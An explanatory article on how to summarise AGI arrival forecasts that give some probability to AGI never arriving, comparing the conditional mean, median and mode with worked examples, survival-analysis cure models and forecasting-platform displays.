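# The conditional mean as a summary of AGI timelines when AGI may never arrive

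## What an AGI timeline is, and how "never" enters the forecast

An AGI timeline is a forecast of how long it will be until someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually reduced to a single figure such as "two years" or "2035". AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, mostly uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, across a wide range of fields. Other forecasters use more or less demanding definitions, and some give their milestone another name.

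People often state an AGI timeline as a single number, as in "I have a two-year AGI timeline". The speaker almost certainly has in mind a range of possible arrival dates, some sooner than two years and some much later, and there are several standard ways to summarize such a range in one number. If the speaker sees any chance that AGI never arrives, the average over all the possibilities isn't a finite number of years, so "two years" can't be that average, though a listener who knows a little statistics will probably assume it is. The speaker may instead mean the average over only the futures in which AGI arrives, the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, or the most likely date. Quite possibly the speaker had no particular statistic in mind.

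### The distribution and its curve

A forecaster has, at least implicitly, a probability distribution, which is a set of possible arrival times with a probability attached to each, adding up to 100%. The arrival time, T, is the number of years from now until someone develops AGI. A small invented forecast will serve as a running example.

| Arrival time (T) | Probability | Probability that AGI has arrived by then |
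|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 42% |
| 5 years | 18% | 60% |
| 10 years | 10% | 70% |
| 30 years | 10% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | |

Real forecasts spread their probability over every year and month, but four dates keep the arithmetic easy.

The right-hand column is the cumulative curve in table form. For any time t, it gives the probability that T is t or less, so it can rise or stay flat but never fall. For an event that is sure to happen, the curve climbs to 100%. In the running example, it steps up to 80% at year 30 and stays there permanently. The missing 20% is the never-probability, π, which is the chance the forecaster gives to AGI never being developed. In any forecast, the curve levels off at 1 − π.

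Medical statisticians have long worked with curves of this kind, because some patients are cured and never relapse. *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* (2026) traces the first models for such data to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. Those models usually track the share of patients who have not yet relapsed, so the curve falls to a plateau instead of rising to one, and the height of the plateau is the cured share. A distribution whose cumulative curve stops short of 100% is called "improper" or "defective". *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) treats this as only a matter of terminology. If T is allowed to be infinite, the missing probability can be assigned to T = ∞, which brings the total back to 100%. In the running example, T = ∞ then has a probability of 20%, and the forecast is coherent.

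The medical analogy is limited because AGI is a single case. Doctors observe many patients, and a long, stable plateau in the data, together with clinical evidence, is a reason to think that some of them are cured, although *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) points out that doctors can't directly observe whether a given patient is cured. Nobody can observe a plateau for AGI in advance, so π is a judgement, and two well-informed people can assign it very different values with no data set to settle the disagreement.

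### What "never" can stand for

A catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic could permanently end the research before anyone builds AGI. A ban on development could also prevent AGI, but only if it holds indefinitely, since a ban that lapses after forty years only delays AGI's arrival. AGI might also be infeasible, either in principle or at any cost that anyone will ever pay. If so, that is already true today without anyone knowing it, whereas a catastrophe or a ban would still have to happen.

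Published forecasts often exclude some of the reasons AGI might never arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave dates for this milestone had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes most catastrophes. The question also asked about feasibility, not adoption, so a society that could build such machines but declined to use them would still count as having reached the milestone.

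The survey team's method for combining the answers then excluded the possibility that AGI is infeasible. Each respondent had given three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves, to each set of three. The cumulative probability in any gamma distribution approaches 100% over time, so a respondent who privately thought there was a one-in-five chance of "never" would have been treated as certain that AGI would arrive, perhaps very late.

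The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, attaches a different condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such conditions are reasonable if the aim is to find out how fast the technology is moving. But the resulting date applies only if nothing gets in the way, and people tend to repeat it without mentioning that condition.

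Some forecasters give "never" little or no weight. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed among the group's standing beliefs that AGI "will eventually be built". Taken literally, this sets π, the probability of "never", at zero, but the group probably meant that π is small. The difference matters because even a 0.1% chance of "never" makes the plain average infinite.

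### "Never" and "not by 2100"

Many forecasts stop at a fixed year, and the remaining probability includes later arrival as well as "never", though it is easy to mistake all of it for "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and forecasters with strong track records. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nine in ten of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%.

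The other 20% combines π with the chance that AGI arrives later, for example in 2110 or 2300. Under this definition, it even includes worlds in which a company builds such a system but never sells access to it, or in which the system stays too expensive to run. So for an expert who answers 80%, the chance that AGI never meets the definition could be anything from zero to 20%. The published figure is compatible with a finite average, if the whole 20% falls on dates in the twenty-second century, and with an infinite one, if any of it is "never".

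*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a long-running question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, has the same problem at a later date. Its scale ends on 25 December 2199. In early 2025, the site's forecasters collectively put 1.7% of their probability after that date, and that 1.7% includes both AGI in 2250 and no AGI at all.

### Four timelines from one forecast

The mean, or expected value, is the average arrival time, calculated by multiplying each possible time by its probability and adding the results. The plain mean includes every scenario and counts "never" as an infinitely long time. The conditional mean includes only the scenarios in which AGI arrives, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to 100%.

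The median is the time by which the probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%, with "never" scenarios counted as ones in which it hasn't. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the time by which that probability reaches 10%. The mode is the most likely arrival time.

The forecaster in the table gives two years the highest probability of any date, 42%, so the mode is two years. The cumulative probability first reaches 50% at year five, where it jumps from 42% to 60%, so the median is five years. The conditional mean is 7.2 years, and the plain mean is infinite. All four correctly describe the same beliefs, but they give different impressions. Someone who hears "two years" is unlikely to realise that the forecaster sees a 58% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

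*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, confuses the mean with the median. A graph caption gives the "mean estimate" on Metaculus as falling from 50 years to five, but the text further down describes the 50-year starting point as a median. The caption is wrong, because Metaculus displays a median. Nobody could calculate a mean from the site's figures without knowing where the probability past 2199 belongs.

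A more damaging confusion followed *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The year in the title was roughly the mode, the single most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views the scenario mainly represented, already had a median of 2028 at publication, and by January 2026 it had moved to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, had compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median really had moved by two years or more, but switching statistics made the change look about a year bigger.

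Kokotajlo's forecast also shows that the invented example is plausible. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) discusses Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. Its median was 2030, and its 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to after 2050. It could be described as a two-year timeline, based on the peak, or a four-year one, based on the median. Ord thinks no single number represents it adequately, since almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like three to five. Readers also tend to treat a named year as a deadline, and may complain that the forecast was wrong once it passes. This seems to describe accurately how people interpret forecasts, and it's a fair objection to every statistic defined above. But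 people still ask forecasters for one number and get one, so it helps to know which statistic it is.

The forecasts published in 2026 differ widely. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. A 2026 listing on Metaculus had a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2028 and October 2036. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel said 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Part of this spread comes from definitions, but Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed.

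The choice of statistic can also move the date by years. In the running example, one person's mode and conditional mean are about five years apart. That is more than the gap between the start of 2028, where the AI Futures range includes 50%, and the Metaculus median. Someone who reads "2028" in one place and "2033" in another, without labels, can't tell whether the two forecasters disagree at all.

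## How the conditional mean is defined and calculated

### Why the plain mean fails

To calculate the plain mean of the running example, we multiply each outcome's number of years by its probability and add the results. The four dates contribute 0.84, 0.90, 1.00 and 3.00 years, or 5.74 in total. The remaining 20%, for "never", also needs a number of years. Leaving it out would count "never" as zero years, as if AGI had arrived today.

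There are two reasonable ways to model "never", and the plain mean fails under both. The more common one assigns the probability of "never" to T = ∞, so the last term is 0.2 × ∞ and the mean is infinite. Mathematicians routinely do this for random processes that may never reach a given state. *Markov Chains* (Weber, 2011), a set of Cambridge lecture notes, defines the mean time to reach a state as the ordinary sum over finite times plus ∞ times the probability of never reaching it. By convention, that last term is zero when the probability is zero.

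The alternative is to give T no value in the scenarios without AGI, just as a person who never marries has no wedding date. With a fifth of the entries blank, the mean across all scenarios is undefined. Leaving T blank may be closer to how people talk, but it's less convenient. If "never" counts as infinitely late, "AGI takes more than ten years" is true in those scenarios and the median still makes sense, whereas if T is blank, the forecaster needs an extra rule to establish either. Spreadsheet programs also skip empty cells when they average a column, so someone who stores a simulated forecast with blanks will get the conditional mean, possibly without noticing. The conditional mean is the same under either model, since it leaves out the never scenarios.

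One could try to keep the plain mean finite by replacing infinity with a very large number of years. The results below use three values of π and the same relative odds among the four dates as in the running example.

| Years standing in for "never" | Mean if π = 0.1% | Mean if π = 20% | Mean if π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 206 | 504 |
| 1 million | 1,007 | 200,006 | 500,004 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 million | 200 million | 500 million |

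With π at 0.1%, a stand-in of 1,000 years gives a mean of 8.2 years, which looks sensible, but there is no reason to choose 1,000 years over a million, and the mean keeps growing with the stand-in. With a stand-in about 500 times as large, the 0.1% forecaster gets the same mean as the 50% forecaster. The mean therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of stand-in unless π is exactly zero.

When statisticians simulate data, they sometimes use a number as a stand-in for the time of an event that never happens. In *Cure models in survival analysis*, a review of methods for data in which some people never experience the event, Amico and Van Keilegom (2017) simulated patients of whom 32% were cured, and suggested 10,000 as the relapse time for the cured. This was harmless because the simulated follow-up lasted ten time units on average and they had no need to average the relapse times. The stand-in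 alone would have added 3,200 to such an average.

Another set of lecture notes, *Section 8 Hitting times*, gives the general rule that an expected time can be finite only if the event is certain to happen. In one example, a random walk goes up one step with probability p and otherwise down one step. The chance that it ever returns to its starting point is 50% if p is 0.75 and 99.9% if p is 0.5005. The mean return time is infinite in both cases. Counting only the walks that return, the mean is 3 steps when p is 0.75 and 1,001 steps when p is 0.5005.

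### Averaging over the scenarios in which AGI arrives

Those last two averages are conditional means. For an AGI forecast with separate dates, the definition is:

E[T | T is finite] = (sum of t × P(T = t) over all finite t) / (1 − π)

E stands for expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The top of the fraction is 5.74, from the running example, and the bottom is 0.8, the probability that AGI arrives at all. Dividing gives 7.175, or about 7.2 years.

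The division is needed because the probabilities of the four dates add up to only 80%, and the weights in an average must add up to 100%. Dividing each probability by 0.8 before averaging gives the same answer.

| Arrival time | Original probability | Probability given that AGI arrives | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 52.5% | 1.05 years |
| 5 years | 18% | 22.5% | 1.125 years |
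| 10 years | 10% | 12.5% | 1.25 years |
| 30 years | 10% | 12.5% | 3.75 years |
| Total | 80% | 100% | 7.175 years |

The division multiplies each date's probability by 1.25, so the relative odds of the dates don't change. Two years, for example, remains two and a third times as likely as five years. In effect, the calculation shares out the 20% for "never" among the four dates in proportion to their original probabilities. It doesn't shift that 20% towards the late dates, though someone who thinks of "never" as extreme lateness might expect it to.

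More than half of the 7.2 years comes from the 30-year date, which has only a one-in-eight chance even after rescaling. The formula also works only if π is less than 100%. If a forecaster is certain that AGI will never arrive, there are no arrival dates to average, and the division becomes 0 / 0.

### Calculating it from the cumulative curve

A forecast that spreads its probability over every possible moment has a density f(t) in place of separate probabilities. The area under the density between two times is the probability of arrival between them, and the whole area is 1 − π. An integral then replaces the sum:

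E[T | T is finite] = (∫ t f(t) dt) / (1 − π), with the integral running from 0 to ∞

Forecasters often publish a cumulative curve instead. If F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by time t, the conditional mean is:

E[T | T is finite] = (∫ [(1 − π) − F(t)] dt) / (1 − π), over the same range

The bracket is the gap between the curve and its eventual plateau. At any time t, this gap is the probability that AGI hasn't arrived yet but will. In the running example, the gap is 0.80 for the first two years, 0.38 for the next three, 0.20 for the five after that and 0.10 for the last twenty. The areas are 1.60, 1.14, 1.00 and 2.00, which again add up to 5.74 and, divided by 0.8, give 7.2 years.

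A graph of the cumulative probability of AGI over time also shows why the plain mean fails. The plain mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line, which includes a strip of height π above the plateau. The strip never ends, so its area is infinite however thin it is. Cutting off the strip and rescaling the remaining area gives the conditional mean.

The same formula appears in medical statistics. Dobler and Musta (2023), in *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations*, compare two treatments when some patients on each are cured. They treat a cured patient's survival time as infinite and propose using the mean for everyone else, E[T | T < ∞]. They knew of hardly any earlier work on it. They prefer the mean to the median and other summaries because it is easier to interpret, since it corresponds to an area under the rescaled survival curve.

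In medical studies, assuming that every uncured patient has the event before some cut-off, perhaps five or ten years for a cancer, guarantees a finite conditional mean. AGI has no such cut-off, so a forecaster who gives enough weight to extremely late dates can have an infinite conditional mean.

### Whether it happens and when

Dividing by 1 − π separates the question of whether AGI will arrive from the question of when it will arrive if it does, which a single cumulative curve combines. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to an event, a family of "cure models" makes the same separation. Amico and Van Keilegom call the probability that the event ever happens "incidence" and the distribution of times among those to whom it does happen "latency". The conditional mean is the mean of the latency distribution and does not reflect incidence.

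The main example uses 286 breast cancer patients and the time until the cancer spread to a distant part of the body. The share of patients whose cancer has not spread this way falls at first, then levels off at around 60% for about 2,770 days. An average time to spread for all 286 would make little sense if most of them are cured. An average for only those who are not cured is meaningful, but it leaves out the chance of being cured, which a patient would most want to know.

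Other fields have the same idea under other names. Economists use "split population" models to study, for instance, how long unemployed people take to find work when some never do. Engineers use "limited-failure population" models for groups of machines in which some never break down.

*Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* expresses the separation as a draw in two stages. A biased coin first decides whether the event happens. If it does, the date is drawn from an ordinary distribution, whose probabilities add up to 100%. In the running example, the coin has an 80% chance of "arrives", and the date is drawn using the rescaled probabilities of 52.5%, 22.5%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Any forecast with a π below 100% can be written this way, so using this form doesn't imply that the causes of "whether" and "when" are unrelated. Readers who look up the formulas should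 check what p means, because it is the probability of "never" in some of these works, including Dobler and Musta, and the probability that the event happens in others, such as *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*.

A model that doesn't allow for "never" can give wrong estimates. Amico and Van Keilegom fitted a standard survival model, with no cured group, to 250 simulated data sets in which about a third of patients were cured and so would never have the event. The model overestimated survival in the baseline group, and its estimates for the effects of the two patient characteristics were wrong, one too high and the other too low. A cure model fitted to the same data gave close estimates of all three. The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to AI researchers' answers don't allow for "never" either, so for any respondent who privately gave it some probability, a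 mean calculated from the curve would probably be too long.

A forecaster can use a single curve instead of estimating the chance of "never" separately. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a systematic review, describes models in which the curve's shape determines that chance. One of them uses a Gompertz distribution with a falling hazard, where the hazard is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the hazard for AGI starts at 16.1% a year and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year, perhaps because the easy ideas run out. The total hazard over all future time is 0.161 / 0.10 = 1.61. The chance that AGI never arrives is then e^−1.61, or 20%, and the conditional mean is about 6.5 years.

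If the starting hazard changes to 6.9% and the fade rate stays the same, the chance of "never" rises to 50% and the conditional mean rises to about 8.3 years. But someone told only the conditional mean can't calculate the chance of "never" without also knowing how fast the hazard fades.

### Reporting it together with π

The conditional mean alone does not indicate how likely AGI is to arrive. Here is the running example alongside two other forecasts with the same relative odds for the four dates but different probabilities for "never".

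| | π = 1% | π = 20% | π = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 5 years | 74% | 60% | 7.5% |
| AGI within 10 years | 87% | 70% | 8.8% |
| Conditional mean | 7.2 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |

All three expect AGI in 7.2 years if it arrives. But one thinks it will almost certainly arrive within a few decades and another thinks it will almost certainly never be built, so those two should probably be making very different plans. Dobler and Musta similarly observe that the mean survival time of uncured patients can be completely unrelated to the share of patients a treatment cures. In the random walks, the walk that is more likely to return also takes far longer to do so.

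Combining both questions into one finite number can mislead, as a hypothetical case from Dobler and Musta shows. Treatment A cures 20% of patients, and the rest live for 24 months on average. Treatment B cures nobody, but patients live for 60 months on average. All the deaths happen within 120 months. The restricted mean is one way to get a single number. It counts any survival time beyond a chosen horizon as equal to that horizon. With a horizon of 120 months, B looks better, with 60 months against 43.2 for A. With a horizon of 240 months, A looks better, with 67.2 months against 60 for B. The ranking changes because how much a cure counts depends on the horizon. Dobler and Musta conclude that it's more informative to compare the cured shares and the survival of the uncured separately.

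For AGI, that means giving the conditional mean together with π, at least whenever π is large enough to matter. The forecaster in the running example could say "about seven years if it arrives, and a 20% chance that it never does". If π were 0.1%, leaving out the chance that AGI never arrives would mislead hardly anyone.

Together, the conditional mean and the probability of "never" also set a minimum on the chance of AGI within a given time, which neither number does alone. Arrival times can't be negative, so if more than half of the probability lay beyond twice the conditional mean, the average would be higher than stated. AGI therefore has at least an even chance of arriving within twice the conditional mean, given that it arrives at all. A forecaster who says "7.2 years, 20% never" must give at least a 40% chance of AGI within about 14 years. With the same conditional mean but 90% for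 "never", the minimum is only 5%. The actual figures are 70% and 8.8%, so the bounds are loose, but they still distinguish the two forecasters.

The conditional mean and π both depend on where the forecaster draws the line between "late" and "never". *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of how households save when they expect AI to transform the economy, cuts off its distribution of arrival dates at 60 years to keep the computation manageable. It assigns any remaining probability to such AI never being invented. The cut-off raises π and lowers the conditional mean. If the forecaster in the running example adopted a 20-year cut-off, the 10% at year 30 would count as "never". π would rise to 30% and the conditional mean would fall to 2.74 / 0.7, or 3.9 years, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the next 20 years would be unchanged.

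A published forecast can leave the same gap. In *broad timelines*, Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything beyond. If arrival in the first three terms is placed at roughly 1.5, 5 and 9 years, the probability-weighted sum is about 3.3 years. If the last 24% all meant "never", the conditional mean would be 3.3 / 0.76, or about 4.4 years. If it all meant arrival after an average of 40 years, the conditional mean would be about 13 years.

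## The median, other percentiles and the mode when AGI may never arrive

### When a percentile exists

Finding a median requires only the order of the outcomes. The forecaster lists them from earliest to latest, with "never" last, and finds the time by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. In the running example, that is year five. Treating "never" as a thousand years or a billion doesn't change the median, because the cumulative probability passes 50% before "never" is counted.

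This works only if the total reaches 50%. The cumulative curve levels off at 1 − π, so the median is finite when π is below 50%. For a forecaster who puts π at 60%, there is no date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. They can say the median is infinite or doesn't exist, but they can't name a year.

Other percentiles have the same limit. The time by which the probability of arrival reaches q exists if q is below 1 − π and doesn't exist if q is above it, so a curve whose total never exceeds 80% has no 90th percentile. When q equals 1 − π, the percentile exists only if the curve reaches that value at some finite time. The running example has an 80th percentile of 30 years, because its last date brings the total to exactly 80%, but a smooth curve that approaches 80% without reaching it has no 80th percentile.

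Low percentiles therefore exist at much higher values of π than high ones do. A 10th percentile exists for any π below 90%, but a 90th percentile exists only if π is no more than 10%. Forecasters often describe their uncertainty with a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Anyone who gives a year for the top of that range has committed to a π of no more than 10%, perhaps without having thought about it.

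Readers can use this to set an upper limit on π. In autumn 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system had a 75th percentile of October 2036. Three quarters of the combined probability fell before that date, so at most a quarter could be on "never".

Guessing a median from a lower percentile is much less safe. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed Daniel Kokotajlo's past views, it found a 2018 forecast of 30% for AI matching human intelligence by 2040, and suggested that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". A 30% chance by 2040 is equally consistent with a median of 2070 and with a π of 60%, which would mean there is no median. The guess is probably reasonable for Kokotajlo, but it relies on separate knowledge that he thought even then that AGI might well arrive within a lifetime.

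### Converting conditional percentiles into unconditional ones

Some forecasters publish percentiles that apply only if AGI arrives. Converting them takes one division. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by time t, and let G(t) be the same probability given that AGI arrives at all. The two differ only by the rescaling that turns 80% into 100% in the running example:

F(t) = (1 − π) × G(t)

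The unconditional q-th percentile is the time t at which F(t) = q. Since F(t) = (1 − π)G(t), at that time G(t) = q / (1 − π), so the unconditional q-th percentile is the conditional percentile at q / (1 − π). If q is larger than 1 − π, this ratio is above 100%, and there is no such percentile.

For the median of the running example, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The rescaled probabilities add up to 52.5% by year two and 75% by year five, so the conditional 62.5th percentile is five years, which matches the median found directly. The conditional median is two years, since 52.5% is more than half. A person with these beliefs who claims a "two-year timeline" could be quoting either the mode or the conditional median.

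The Forecasting Research Institute published figures of this kind from its spring 2026 survey, Wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked in which year this would happen if it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

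| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. By the rule above, the unconditional median is the conditional 62.5th percentile, which is halfway between the 50th and the 75th. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives a median of 2057 or 2058.

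The institute states the condition in its text, but its heading describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who reads only the heading could conclude that the experts see even odds of AGI by 2050, but their combined answers imply about 40%. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80%. Their conditional median was 2047, so their answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by that year.

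The condition is also "before 2100", not "ever". This matters for the strict conditional median, given that AGI ever arrives, which would be 2050 if the remaining 20% all meant "never" and 2057 or 2058 if it all meant a late arrival. The unconditional median is unaffected, because only the probability before 2058 enters the calculation.

Another reason for caution is that the 80% and the three years are median answers to separate questions. An expert who gave the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another, so the figures may not form one coherent distribution. The 2057–58 result describes a hypothetical expert who gave the median answer to every question.

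### Whether the median or the conditional mean is later

AGI forecasts usually have a right skew, with a long tail of late dates and no matching early tail, because AGI can't arrive before today. The tail makes the conditional mean later than the conditional median. In the running example, the mean is 7.2 years and the median is two years. The "never" scenarios push the unconditional median later but don't change the conditional mean. Whether the unconditional median or the conditional mean is later depends on how large π is and how long the tail is.

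The exponential distribution gives a clean case. It describes an event with a constant hazard, here among the scenarios in which AGI arrives. If the conditional mean is m years, then

G(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

When t equals m, this is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. The conditional mean of an exponential distribution is therefore always its conditional 63.2nd percentile, whatever m is. The unconditional median is the conditional percentile at 0.5 / (1 − π). The two coincide when

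0.5 / (1 − π) = 1 − 1/e

so 1 − π is 0.5 / 0.632, or 0.791, and π is about 21%. Below that the conditional mean is later, and above it the median is later. Solving for the median itself gives m × ln[(1 − π) / (0.5 − π)], which grows without limit as π approaches 50%.

The table below applies this to an exponential distribution with a conditional mean of 7.2 years, alongside the running example's four dates with their relative odds unchanged.

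| π | Conditional mean, both cases | Median, exponential | Median, running example's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 years | 5.0 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 7.2 years | 5.8 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 7.2 years | 7.0 years | 5 years |
| 30% | 7.2 years | 9.0 years | 5 years |
| 40% | 7.2 years | 12.9 years | 10 years |
| 49% | 7.2 years | 28.2 years | 30 years |
| 60% | 7.2 years | None | None |

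With the running example's odds, 75% of the conditional probability falls before the conditional mean, rather than 63.2%, so the median crosses the conditional mean at a higher π of 1 − 0.5 / 0.75, or one third. For any distribution, the median is later than the conditional mean if the overall probability of AGI by the conditional mean is below 50%.

For the panel's experts, the unconditional median seems to be later than the conditional mean. The mean date given arrival before 2100 is about 2054 if the probability within each quarter of their conditional distribution is spread evenly over its years, with the last quarter running from 2065 to 2100. The same answers give a conditional median of 2050 and an unconditional median of 2057 or 2058.

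The median is very sensitive to π when π is near 50%. In the exponential case, a forecaster who raises π from 40% to 49% more than doubles the median without changing their view of when AGI will arrive if it ever does. Someone tracking that forecaster's median would probably assume that progress had been slower than expected.

### The mode

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a post by Lewis on the forum LessWrong, considers the conditional mean and the median as readings of the phrase in its title. A commenter replied that they usually think in terms of the mode, and that this tends to make timelines look shorter. That is correct for right-skewed forecasts, because the distribution peaks towards the early end and the long tail that makes the mean and median later doesn't affect the mode.

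If the mode must be a date, π has no effect on it either, because changing π multiplies every date's probability by the same factor. But "never" is also a possible outcome, and in the running example it would become the most likely one if π rose above about 34%. A forecaster with π at 40% could still truthfully give two years as the most likely date while thinking "never" more likely.

The mode can also be almost uninformative. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The most likely year is the next one, because arrival in any later year requires all the years before it to pass without AGI, yet the median is 69 years. The most likely year would still be the next one if the chance were 20% a year.

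The mode also depends on the size of the time slots. In the early 2026 forecast by Kokotajlo that Toby Ord discusses in *broad timelines*, the most likely year was 2028, which falls in the current US presidential term, but the next term was more likely than the current one (35% against 28%).

A scenario has to follow one course of events, so the most likely year is a natural choice. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the most likely year in *AI 2027*, and added a note in November 2025 to make this clear. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians very prominently, which made it easier for the newspapers to draw mistaken comparisons.

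Some of those comparisons involved another figure, which the project calls the "arrival date with median parameters". The forecasters calculate it by setting every input of their model to its median and running the model once. The project warns that this date sometimes differs significantly from the median arrival date across many simulated runs.

Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each independently takes one year with a probability of 60% or five years with a probability of 40%. One year is both the mode and the median for each step, so adding up the steps gives two years. But the chance that both are quick is only 36%. There is a 48% chance that one is quick and the other slow, which takes six years, and a 16% chance that both are slow, which takes ten. Six years is therefore both the mode and the median of the total. Forecasters who add up the most likely duration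 of each step can get the timeline wrong in the same way, and with skewed delays the result is usually too short.

### What forecasting platforms display

Lewis guesses that most people mean the median when they give a timeline, because the median seems very common where people define the figure. He cites Metaculus, Manifold, Epoch AI and the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, though one of these does not use the median. The guess is plausible, but people who publish a definition are probably more careful than people who mention a timeline in conversation, so the examples are weak evidence about casual speech.

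According to Metaculus's help pages, the lines on its charts for date questions mark the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. But in autumn 2025, the question page for the first general AI system showed "Oct 2033" under the label "Current estimate", which could describe any of the statistics in this comparison.

If a question has an open upper end, forecasters can put probability beyond the last date on the scale, and the question can resolve as "later than" that date. For example, a question on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than 29 March 2022. The booster flew in 2023, but the question would have resolved the same way if it had never flown. On the general AI question, "never" also counts as later than the end of the scale, so the displayed median is unconditional.

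The distinction hardly affects the general AI question, because its forecasters put only 1.7% of their probability after 2199. In early 2025 Metaculus showed a median of April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. Even if all of that 1.7% meant "never", the conditional median would be only one to three months earlier than the displayed one. A less demanding Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had 1.0% after its final date in late 2024.

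Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, shows a mean. Its market *AGI When?* asks for the year in which an AI system exists that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try hard to tell it from a human. The headline is a year followed by the word "expected". One trader was puzzled to see "2031 expected" when the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which implied a median no later than 2029. Another explained that the site multiplies each year by its probability and adds the results. According to its description, the market is meant to find the community's median, not the mean shown in the headline.

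The average stays finite even if traders give "never" some weight, because the last option, 2049, also covers every later year and "never". In effect, the headline average is a restricted mean with 2049 as its horizon. Moving the last option to 2099 would make the headline average later, even if nobody changed their mind about AGI.

The research organisation Epoch AI gives the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile for each forecast in its review, rather than a single headline figure. Most of the forecasts date from 2022 or earlier. Their definitions differ, and several concern transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When a percentile lies beyond a forecast's range, the review often lists it as ">2100" or ">3000". A model by Tom Davidson, for example, gives only a 20% chance by 2100, so its median appears as ">2100", which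 is accurate whether the median is in 2150 or doesn't exist.

Other entries are more definite than the beliefs behind them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to those two points. As with the survey by Grace and colleagues, such a curve always climbs to 100%, and this one reached 90% in 2241. But a forecast with a π of 25% and an exponential distribution with a conditional mean of 35 years, counted from 2022, matches both points equally well and has no 90th percentile. We can't tell from Karnofsky's two numbers which forecast is closer to what he believed. Epoch AI warns that its extrapolation probably misses important aspects of his views.

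The same beliefs can therefore look quite different on different sites. If years are counted from the end of 2026, Metaculus would show the running example's forecast as 2031, with quartiles of 2028 and 2056. A Manifold market ending in 2049 would show "2036 expected" as its headline, and Epoch AI's format would list 2028, 2031 and something like ">2100".

The final table gives the statistics for the running example and for two other values of π, with the same relative odds among the four dates. The restricted mean uses a 23-year horizon to match the market that ends in 2049.

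| Statistic | π = 0% | π = 20% (running example) | π = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 7.2 years | Infinite | Infinite |
| Conditional mean | 7.2 years | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| Restricted mean, 23-year horizon | 6.3 years | 9.6 years | 16.3 years |
| 10th percentile | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
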